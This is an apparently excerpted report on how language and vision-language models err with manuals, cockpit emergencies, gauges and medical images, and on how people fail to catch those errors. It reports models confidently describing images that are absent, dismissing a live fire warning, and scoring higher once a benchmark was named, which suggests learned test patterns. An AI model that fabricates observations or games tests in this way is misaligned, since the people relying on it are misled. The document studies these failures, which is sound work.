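| Electrical fire, Cessna | Opened the cabin vents while the fire warning was on | To clear the smoke | Open them only when the fire is out |
| Electrical fire, Cessna, once out | Left the cabin heat, standby battery or avionics off | Safer after a fire | Turn them back on if the flight needs electrical power |
| High voltage, Cessna | Left the first avionics circuit on | Needed for radio and navigation | Switch it off immediately |
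| Engine fire, Piper | Closed the flap that lets cooling air out of the engine | To starve the fire of air | Open it |
| Propeller turning too fast, Piper | Shut the engine down | The speed control must have failed | Keep the engine running at reduced power |

General ability helped less with these emergencies than with the other tasks. Across the 12 models, each ten-point rise in overall success went with a rise of about four points on the 20 tasks in these scenarios and about 12 points on the other 53. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of runs on the 20 emergency tasks, compared with 80% on 20 other tasks that weaker models had found equally hard.

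Models also dismissed correct readings. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max read the "ELECTRICAL FIRE" warning and concluded that it was probably left over from a fire that was already out, although the warning was live. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose to leave the standby battery armed, although the handbook requires it to be off, so the simulated fire kept burning. The model's next five checks all returned the fire warning, but it reasoned that the light might stay on until a reset, opened the vents, restored the power and submitted. Nine of the 12 models failed all 30 of their runs on electrical fires.

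The equivalent error with the pump would be to see 3 bar on the gauge and conclude that the needle is stuck. Needles do sometimes stick, so the explanation is plausible, but the procedure still requires a reading of zero.

None of these models was fine-tuned on the handbooks for the test, though they may have seen both in their original training, since the handbooks are public. The results don't show how much fine-tuning or a retrieved checklist would have helped. Either might correct the departures in the table, since each departure contradicts a specific line in the handbook.

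It is less clear that either would cure the omissions, because the models could often perform the steps they left out. When GPT-5.6 Sol omitted a step, it performed that step in another run of the same task 88% of the time, though this figure is based on only 25 omissions. The study also tested six of the models on 1,200 multiple-choice questions about aviation. Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about the same, but Qwen succeeded in only 18.7% of the cockpit runs, while DeepSeek succeeded in 46.1%. An organisation that tests its fine-tuned model only with questions about the manual could fail to notice that the model carries out the procedures poorly.

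### Diagrams, photographs and gauges

The simulated cockpit supplied its readings as text. On a real pump, much of the information is visual, and so is part of the manual. A drawing may be the only place that shows which of two similar valves is V7. Converting the manual into plain text for training removes the drawing but keeps the instruction to open V7. A model trained on that text can repeat the instruction without any information about where the valve is.

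A vision-language model can use the drawing, a photograph of the pump or a picture of its gauge. It converts the image into lists of numbers and processes them together with the words of the question. Reading an instrument is harder than recognising it because, as *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) explains, the model has to locate fine details precisely and then do arithmetic, such as working out how much each mark on the scale represents.

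Models have quickly become better at reading still instruments. Google DeepMind (2026) presents instrument reading as a main strength of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and developed it with Boston Dynamics, whose Spot robot inspects industrial sites. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a vendor's article, gives a success rate of 23% for the previous version and 86% for this one. The rate rises to 93% when the model can zoom in on the image and run code to measure proportions.

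The earlier calculation shows how useful such accuracy is. Suppose the gauge is at zero four times out of five, and a camera system judges this correctly 93% of the time, whether or not the gauge is at zero. For simplicity, this example ignores the other isolation steps.

| | System reports zero | System reports pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge at zero | 74.4% | 5.6% |
| Gauge not at zero | 1.4% | 18.6% |

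The error rate falls from 20% to 7% (5.6% + 1.4%). When the system reports zero, it is right 98.2% of the time (74.4 out of 75.8). That would pass a 95% threshold, but about one in 54 of these reports would still be for a pump under pressure.

With a less accurate system, the benefit can disappear. If the system were right only 75% of the time, it would wrongly report pressure in 20% of all cases and correctly report it in 15%. "Zero" would then be the likelier answer whatever the system reported, and the lowest possible error rate would again be 20%. In this example, a reading lowers the error rate only if the system is right more than 80% of the time. A less accurate reading could still be a useful reason to stop and check.

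Moving needles are much harder for these models to read. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) filmed three kinds of instrument as their readings rose, fell, or rose and then fell. They gave the 54 videos to GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. To pass, a model needed an average error of at most 5% on a normalised scale and a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true readings. GPT-5.4 passed in two settings with one straight-scale gauge, and every model failed in all other configurations.

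Some models repeated one value while the needle moved. Others held a value for several frames and then jumped to another. The needle was at a different position in each frame the models received, so speed wasn't the only problem. All of the models could read the clock in the video almost perfectly.

This matters when a fitter opens the drain and the pressure starts to fall. A model watching the gauge might keep reporting 3 bar, which wastes time, or report that the pressure is still falling after it has stopped, which is dangerous. For the isolation check, a still picture taken after the needle has settled is safer than a video. For tasks that involve tracking a changing value, an ordinary electronic pressure sensor supplies the number, so the model doesn't have to read a dial.

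### Describing things that are not there

Models that accept images can also fabricate answers in a new way, by describing something that isn't in the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models asked about a missing picture often described one that would support their answer. These descriptions were not noticeably different from the ones they gave of real pictures. Just mentioning the test's name raised the models' scores significantly, which suggests that they had learned patterns in its questions.

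If a camera cable comes loose, a model might still report that the gauge is at zero, and a reader couldn't detect the error from the wording. *Mirage Probes* (2026) finds that researchers can detect signs of this behaviour in a model's internal state, so software might eventually flag it. A simpler precaution is to have an ordinary program check that a recent image has arrived before the model answers. An organisation can also test its model without the pictures. If the score hardly falls, the model wasn't using them much.

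*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem in embodied agents, which plan actions for a robot or a simulated body. Most of the tests used text. Each model received a household task and a list of the objects in the room, and had to produce a set of goals. The researchers created 2,574 mismatches of four kinds between task and room. The table gives the share of absent objects or replaced names that three models used anyway in VirtualHome, one of the two simulated environments.

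| Mismatch | Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task mentions an irrelevant object that isn't there | 61% | 3% | 0% |
| An object that the task needs is missing | 37% | 31% | 46% |
| The list uses a synonym, such as "pail" for "bucket" | 27% | 27% | 37% |
| Everything the task needs is missing | 66% | 61% | 40% |

The larger models had learned to ignore irrelevant objects, but their plans still used objects that the task required and that didn't exist. All three did better in the other environment, where the tasks were simpler. The synonym errors are less serious in a kitchen than they would be in a plant, where "drain valve" and "vent valve" may be different parts.

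Some plans named no absent object but still made no sense. When a model was asked to turn on a washing machine in a room without one, it set the goal of turning on the shower. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet named no absent object, it declined or produced an empty plan in 66% of cases where everything was missing, but in only 6% of cases where one necessary object was missing. In a pump room, one missing part is a more likely problem than having no pump at all.

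Feedback helped more when it was specific. When everything was missing, telling the small Llama model that its plan didn't match the room lowered its rate from 66% to 59%, while naming the absent objects lowered it to 25%. Naming them requires a program that already has a correct list of what is in the room. In a small test of three vision-language models, supplying both an image and a text description also worked better than either alone. One model's rate of planning with irrelevant absent objects was 37% with the image, 33% with the text and 24% with both.

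These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones make similar errors. Yeke and colleagues sorted the cases in which GPT-5.4 should have abstained. It invented a target in 430 of them and assumed a state it hadn't verified in 134. In another 188, it proposed to squeeze or lift an object to learn something the robot had no sensor to detect.

### Medical images and specialist training

Fine-tuning a vision-language model on images from an organisation's own field might prevent such errors, but some of the closest evidence, which comes from medicine, is discouraging. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, tested ten models on 1,000 image-question pairs. The images were X-rays, CT and MRI scans, heart traces and pictures of tissue samples.

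A quarter of the questions were ordinary ones about the image. Another quarter came with an image of the wrong type, such as a heart trace for a question about a scan. The rest contained a false assumption or stated a false clinical claim. The table compares general and medical models of equal size by the percentage of questions they got right.

| Model | Ordinary question | Wrong type of image | False assumption | False claim | Overall |
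|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, general, 4 billion weights | 64.8 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 19.6 | 64.2 |
| MedGemma, medical, 4 billion | 51.2 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, general, 7 billion | 42.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-Med, medical, 7 billion | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |

The general models did better on every kind of question. Between the two smaller models, the gap was 14 points on ordinary questions but 72 points on questions with a false assumption. The medical models' main weakness was accepting these false assumptions. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs can teach a similar habit of always answering.

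The models in each pair are the same size but differ in more than medical training, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training caused the weakness. MedGemma, for instance, comes from Google's Gemma family, while Qwen3-VL comes from Alibaba. A larger general model had the best overall score, 72.9%, but the top four models, including a medical one with 27 billion weights, weren't statistically distinguishable.

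Nearly every model did poorly on false claims, with an average score of 15.8% and a best score of 38.0%. In the pump example, a fitter might send a photograph of a gauge showing 3 bar and write, "Pressure's at zero, so I can open it." If the model gives more weight to the sentence than to the photograph, the camera adds no protection when the fitter most needs it.

*MedHallTune* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results for medical models. It compared 12 general and 14 medical open models on questions with and without a false premise, scoring each answer from 1 to 10. Several early medical models scored poorly and lowered the medical average, but recent ones matched or slightly beat the general models. For clinical accuracy on questions with a false premise, the best medical model scored 5.09 and the best general model 4.99. The version of LLaVA-Med tested here scored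 5.03, close to the top, whereas LLaVA-Med came last in Cao and Peng's test, so the ranking evidently depends a great deal on the version and the test.

The same study also tried to fix the problem by training models on misleading questions. GPT-4o generated about a million question-and-answer pairs for more than 100,000 medical images. In roughly half, the question mentions something that isn't in the image, gives something in the image the wrong attributes, or distorts medical knowledge, and the answer corrects the mistake. The other half are ordinary questions, which keep the model from learning to contradict everything. Models trained on only one half did worse than those trained on both.

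| Model | False premise, before | False premise, after | No false premise, before | No false premise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 5.03 | 5.92 | 6.28 | 6.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.28 | 5.29 | 6.12 | 6.17 |
| InternVL2.5 | 4.82 | 4.97 | 6.03 | 6.49 |

The scores are for clinical accuracy. All three models improved on both kinds of question, so they didn't simply become more likely to say that something was absent. LLaVA-Med gained most on questions about things that weren't in the image, where its score rose from 4.69 to 6.25. Describing things that aren't there is the error an organisation would most want to remove from a model that reads gauges and valve positions.

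GPT-4o also marked the answers, which could favour models trained on its own writing. But LLaVA-Med's score on false premises still rose, from 4.91 to 5.86, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked them. A smaller training set generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro worked about as well as a set of the same size from GPT-4o. Two people with medical training ranked a sample of answers in much the same order as GPT-4o did.

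On the study's scale, a score of 5 or 6 means generally accurate with some minor errors or omissions, so even the best fine-tuned model was far from dependable. The gains also didn't carry over to every other medical test. InternVL2.5's score fell from 45.5% to 38.1% on the open questions in one test and from 57.9% to 50.7% on another.

An organisation could build similar examples from photographs of its own equipment. It would pair a picture of a gauge at 3 bar with a fitter's claim that the pressure is zero, and train the model to reply that the gauge shows 3 bar and the pump must stay closed. It would also need about as many pictures in which the fitter's claim is true. Nobody in these studies has tried this on industrial equipment. The training could teach the model only how to compare a claim with a picture, so the model would still need a new picture each time a fitter asked.

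## Whether a wrong answer will be caught before it is acted on

None of the methods described so far removes every wrong answer, so safety also depends on what people do with the answers. If a model gives a fitter the old torque of 45 Nm, the fitter may crush the softer gasket unless they check page 4 of Revision B before tightening the bolts.

### What it takes to catch an error

User-side verification means that the person who asked a question checks the answer before acting on it. This requires a source that doesn't depend on the model, such as the current manual or the gauge, and the skill to judge whether the answer agrees with that source. The person also needs time to check and a reason to doubt the answer.

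An experienced fitter at a bench, with Revision B open, has all of these. The fitter knows roughly what torque a bolt of that size takes and can check page 4 in a minute. A new employee alone at night, with hot water spraying from the pump, may have none of them. The manual is in the office, the employee can't interpret the valve tags, and the leak gets worse every minute. The employee is asking a model which valve to close because they don't know, so a wrong answer won't surprise them.

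The chance of catching an error is a product, in which each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

share of errors caught = P(doubts the answer) × P(reaches a source in time) × P(judges correctly)

Suppose the fitter checks nine answers in ten, always has the manual, and spots 95% of the errors they check. The fitter then catches 0.9 × 1 × 0.95, or about 86% of errors. If the new employee doubts one answer in five, can reach the manual in time in a quarter of those cases, and then recognises half of the errors, they catch 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 2.5%. These invented figures show why one missing requirement can make the whole check fail. Even if the new employee always had the manual, they would catch only 10% of errors.

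Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* that people can often check a model's answers on other subjects against what they already know, but patients may lack the expertise to judge medical advice. *What's the Difference?* (2026) adds that lacking that expertise makes lay users more easily swayed by a system's suggestions. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to a system more as its output gets harder to check independently, and non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often.

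### Why a more accurate model may be no safer

The number of wrong answers that people act on depends on both the model and its users:

wrong answers acted on = error rate × share of errors missed

Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong and its users, who have learned to distrust it, miss 20% of the errors. Out of 1,000 questions, 100 get a wrong answer and people act on 20 of them. The organisation then installs a model that gets 4% wrong. After weeks of good answers, users check less and miss 60% of the errors. Now 40 questions get a wrong answer and people act on 24 of them, four more than before.

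In this example, the better model is safer only if users miss fewer than half of its errors. If its error rate were below 2%, it would be safer even if nobody checked its answers, because people could act on fewer than 20 wrong answers per 1,000. So careless users can cancel out a moderate improvement in accuracy, but not a large enough one. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are.

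*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that gives real values for both terms. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with help from an image-reading model, which was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). The researchers counted 12 of those errors (10%) in which adopting the model's mistake did harm. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.23%, or about one diagnosis in 440. The count of 12 presumably leaves out cases in which the pathologist would have been wrong anyway.

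No user study in this area seems to have compared how often people check a more accurate model and a less accurate one, so it remains an assumption that they check the more accurate one less. The assumption is reasonable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, which attributes over-reliance on automated systems to where people direct their limited attention. A fitter with other work to do has little reason to check a system that has been right for a month.

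### What a correct answer costs

Checking also takes time, and Sturm and colleagues accounted for that time in their comparison at BMW. They started from a measure proposed in *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), which divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs one cent and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs four cents on average.

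The BMW version adds the people who use the model. Its terms are:

- G is the cost of generating one answer.
- V is the cost of having a person check it, which the researchers set at $0.10.
- H is the cost of having a person find the answer without the model, set at $1.
- S is the share of the model's answers that are correct.
- R is the chance that a user who has received a wrong answer tries the model again instead of giving up and doing the work by hand.

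Every attempt costs G + V. With probability 1 − S the answer is wrong, and the user then either starts again, at the same expected cost C, or pays H:

C = G + V + (1 − S) × [R × C + (1 − R) × H]

Solving for C gives the extended cost-of-pass:

C = [G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)] / [1 − R(1 − S)]

If G is $0.01 and R is 0.8, both chosen for illustration, a weak model that is right 5% of the time costs (0.11 + 0.2 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.30/0.24, or $1.25 per answer. A strong model that is right 90% of the time costs 0.13/0.92, or about $0.14 per answer.

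Some algebra shows that a model costs more than manual work whenever

S < (G + V)/H

With these values, the limit is 11%. The user's persistence, R, affects how much money a bad model wastes but not this limit. If users of the weak model gave up after one wrong answer, each question would cost $1.06 instead of $1.25.

Sturm and colleagues calculated that answering a question on BMW's quality-management tickets cost $1.43 using a model without fine-tuning or retrieval, compared with $1 by hand. At their prices, generating an answer with that model cost at most about 0.15 cents, so nearly all the expense was for human work. Under their formula, a result above $1 also implies that the model answered at most about one ticket question in ten correctly. To reach $1.43, users would have to retry at least three-quarters of the time.

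### The effect of errors that users miss

The formula assumes that every check finds the error, that users never reject a correct answer, and that each retry has an independent chance of success. A model that has learned the wrong torque value may give it every time, and retrying then only adds to the cost.

Missed errors can be added with two more terms. Let m be the share of wrong answers that pass the user's check, and D the damage done when someone acts on one:

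C = [G + V + (1 − S) × (mD + (1 − m)(1 − R)H)] / [1 − R(1 − S)(1 − m)]

When m is zero, this is the BMW formula again. The table uses the same illustrative values as before and adds a model that is right half the time.

| Share of answers right | Cost if checks find every error | Cost if users miss 30% of errors, ignoring damage | Cost if each missed error does $20 of damage | Final answers that are wrong |
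|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.25 | $0.52 | $12.70 | 61% |
| 50% | $0.35 | $0.25 | $4.42 | 21% |
| 90% | $0.14 | $0.13 | $0.77 | 3% |

If an organisation ignores the damage wrong answers do, careless checking seems to save money, because a user who accepts a wrong answer stops paying for retries. The model that is right 5% of the time then seems to cost half as much as manual work, even though 61% of the answers people end up with are wrong.

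Even the strong model costs more than manual work once a missed error does more than about $27 of damage. A ruined gasket and an hour of lost production could easily cost more than that. This comparison slightly favors manual work because it assumes manual answers are always right. Erol and colleagues make a similar assumption about experts. If manual answers are wrong 1% of the time, the break-even damage rises to about $40.

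BMW's conclusion that retrieval is worth its extra cost probably still holds after this change, because users have fewer errors to miss when the system makes fewer. But the dollar figures depend on m, which can be much larger than zero.

### How well people judge answers by reading them

People who see only an answer are poor at telling whether it is correct. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered online. Four physicians rated 44% of the model's answers as low in accuracy. Lay participants then judged a selection of the doctors' and the model's answers in three experiments of 100 people each.

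Participants guessed whether a doctor or a model had written an answer correctly only 50% to 53% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance. They were equally confident whether they guessed right or wrong. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they were about as willing to follow them. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians considered only possibly accurate, so not all of them were plainly false.

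Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this more precisely in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and then estimate the probability that its answer was right. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means every right answer received a higher estimate than every wrong one.

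| Model | Score of the model's own probabilities | Score of people reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities therefore helped show which answers to doubt, but little of this information reached the reader. These models are old, and newer ones may express uncertainty better.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging whether an answer was right. In one set of questions, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Across the experiments, people's judgments scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

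On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They had no knowledge of the subject and nowhere to look it up, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases, so overruling it didn't improve accuracy.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Professional knowledge helps, but it doesn't reliably protect people from a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the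 researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

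According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model. Consulting it was optional, so the harm came from advice that physicians had sought out, as a fitter would. Every physician had access to some version of the advice, so the trial doesn't show whether faulty advice was worse than none. It also doesn't show whether the training helped, because every physician who took part had been trained.

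An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, compared radiologists with different levels of experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
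|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so an organisation that checks its staff's performance only in those cases won't learn who can catch the model's errors. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the percentages don't apply directly to a working system.

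Using a capable model doesn't necessarily help a knowledgeable person reason better either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own.

None of these experiments involved fitters, manuals or emergencies. A torque is easier to check than a diagnosis because the manual gives the correct value on page 4, so fitters with the manual at hand may catch more wrong answers than these doctors did. People in an emergency would probably catch fewer.

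### Giving users another place to look

One possible remedy is to make checking easy. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose answers were wrong half the time. Participants could search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Many participants still accepted wrong answers. Some checked every answer and others checked none, and this depended mainly on attitudes they already held, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer itself. A search box next to the answer may therefore mostly help people who would have checked anyway.

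Participants agreed with a friendlier chatbot's wrong answers more often than with a neutral one's. People who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, while people who used ordinary web search didn't. This is only a correlation, and participants earned just £0.10 per question. A second model could also be less useful for a company's own manual, since it was either never trained on the text or trained on the same edition.

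### Showing the sources

A retrieval system can show the relevant passages beside its answer, which gives the user a source and saves time. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested such a system with 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the model's answer with its citations. They judged whether each citation supported the model's answer, and they could change their own answers.

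The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. All the physicians saw citations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the citations and how much from the answer itself.

The citations helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of the physicians found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But these percentages imply that 11 of the model's 24 wrong answers on those questions appeared to have support.

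Such errors were the hardest to resist. The table covers cases where the physician and the model initially disagreed and one of them was right.

| Physician's view of the citations | Wrong physicians who adopted the model's right answer | Right physicians who kept their answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

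Most physicians gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, while almost all kept their answer when no citation did. The researchers didn't randomly assign which wrong answers seemed to have support, so part of the difference may come from the questions. A confusing question may make a physician both more likely to misread a citation and less sure of their own answer.

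The physicians in the experiment had also committed to an answer before seeing the model's, so any disagreement gave them a reason to doubt the model's answer. A fitter who asks for a torque normally has no figure in mind, so one in a hurry may accept a figure that is on the cited page but belongs to different bolts.

### Explaining the answer

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists in the United States to four groups. One group had no model. The second received a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, the third received a list of five possible diagnoses, and the fourth received one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist worked through 20 cases with images.

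Physicians were 12.2 percentage points more accurate with the model's step-by-step reasoning than without the model, and 7.2 points more accurate than with the single diagnosis. Neither the single diagnosis nor the list produced a statistically detectable improvement over working alone. Spitzer and colleagues say the reasoning helped because it made the model's errors easier for physicians to find.

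Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model in 80.0% of cases with the list, 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the single diagnosis, which was a nearly bare answer. They therefore caught about as many of these errors with the single diagnosis as with reasoning. Part of the advantage of reasoning came from the model's higher accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. Radiologists also followed its correct diagnoses somewhat more often when it reasoned. When the researchers kept only cases in which the model was consistently right or consistently wrong in every format, the benefit of reasoning over the other formats was no longer significant.

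The poor result for the list matters for manuals, because a cautious designer might have a model offer several possible causes for a fault. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering anything else.

Visual explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* also summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and showing visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

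### Expressing uncertainty

A model's answer can also include a statement of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people were more confident in the answers when the wording was more confident. When the researchers selected only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy.

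Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. The wording gave them a reason to doubt, but they still lacked a source and the knowledge to find a better answer. The same warning might be enough for a fitter with the manual at hand, and it would be more useful if it gave the page number.

This remedy also depends on good calibration, since an overconfident model would write "I am sure" before torques it never learned.

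### Whether a manual's style hides errors

A model fine-tuned on a manual learns to write like the manual, with part numbers, exact values and short commands. This could make its wrong answers harder to notice. When a model without this training calls a pump's casing bolts "the screws on the lid", the wording shows that it is unfamiliar with the pump. "Tighten casing bolts to 52 Nm" looks copied from the manual even if the torque is wrong.

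The evidence for this is indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people defer to models more, but found no studies that tested this directly. The experiments on length and friendliness show that style can change how people respond to wrong answers even when the facts stay the same. But fine-tuned models often give short answers, and Steyvers and colleagues found that shorter explanations made people less confident. The effects of fine-tuning could therefore partly cancel out.

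Apparently nobody has tested whether the style of a specialist field makes errors harder to see. A manufacturer could test this by giving two groups of fitters the same answers, some of them wrong, in everyday wording for one group and in the manual's wording for the other. If the second group missed more errors, the style would be the cause.

### Testing before use

An organisation can measure a model's error rate before anyone relies on it, but a perfect test score says less than it seems to. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time satisfies

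(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without an error, the organisation can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/n.

| Tests, all passed | Error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 26 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,417 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

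The Bosch maintenance assistant placed the right document in its top three for all 26 test queries, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in nine, at 95% confidence. A model that answered all 1,417 of BMW's test questions on its car manuals correctly could still be wrong as often as about once in 470 questions. For a test of n questions, this upper limit is about 3/n with no errors, 4.7/n with one error and 6.3/n with two.

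The tests have to be independent. A hundred rewordings of the question about the casing bolts are a good test of whether the model can handle different wording, but they all depend on one fact, so they don't count as a hundred separate tests of the manual.

The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test. If all 300 questions have answers written in one place in the manual, a perfect score gives no assurance about questions such as what torque the floor bolts need or whether the pump is isolated now. An organisation that wants a 1% limit for each of the four kinds of question needs 300 of each. It has to repeat the tests after retraining the model or changing the manual.

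The other half of the calculation, the share of errors that users miss, needs its own test. The organisation can plant wrong answers in a training exercise, where nobody will act on them, and count how many the fitters catch. If they catch all of 50 independent planted errors, the same rule puts the share they miss below 6%. If the model has also answered 300 test questions without an error, the share of answers that are wrong and acted on is below 1% × 6%, or 6 in 10,000. Both limits hold with at least 90% confidence. Testing the model alone would take about 5,000 questions without an error to establish the same limit.

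This works only if the planted errors resemble the model's own. Fitters will easily catch a torque of 500 Nm, so the exercise should also include subtler errors, such as giving the P21's torque for the P20 or leaving the gauge check out of the isolation procedure. People also tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested, so the exercise will probably underestimate how many errors they miss on an ordinary day.
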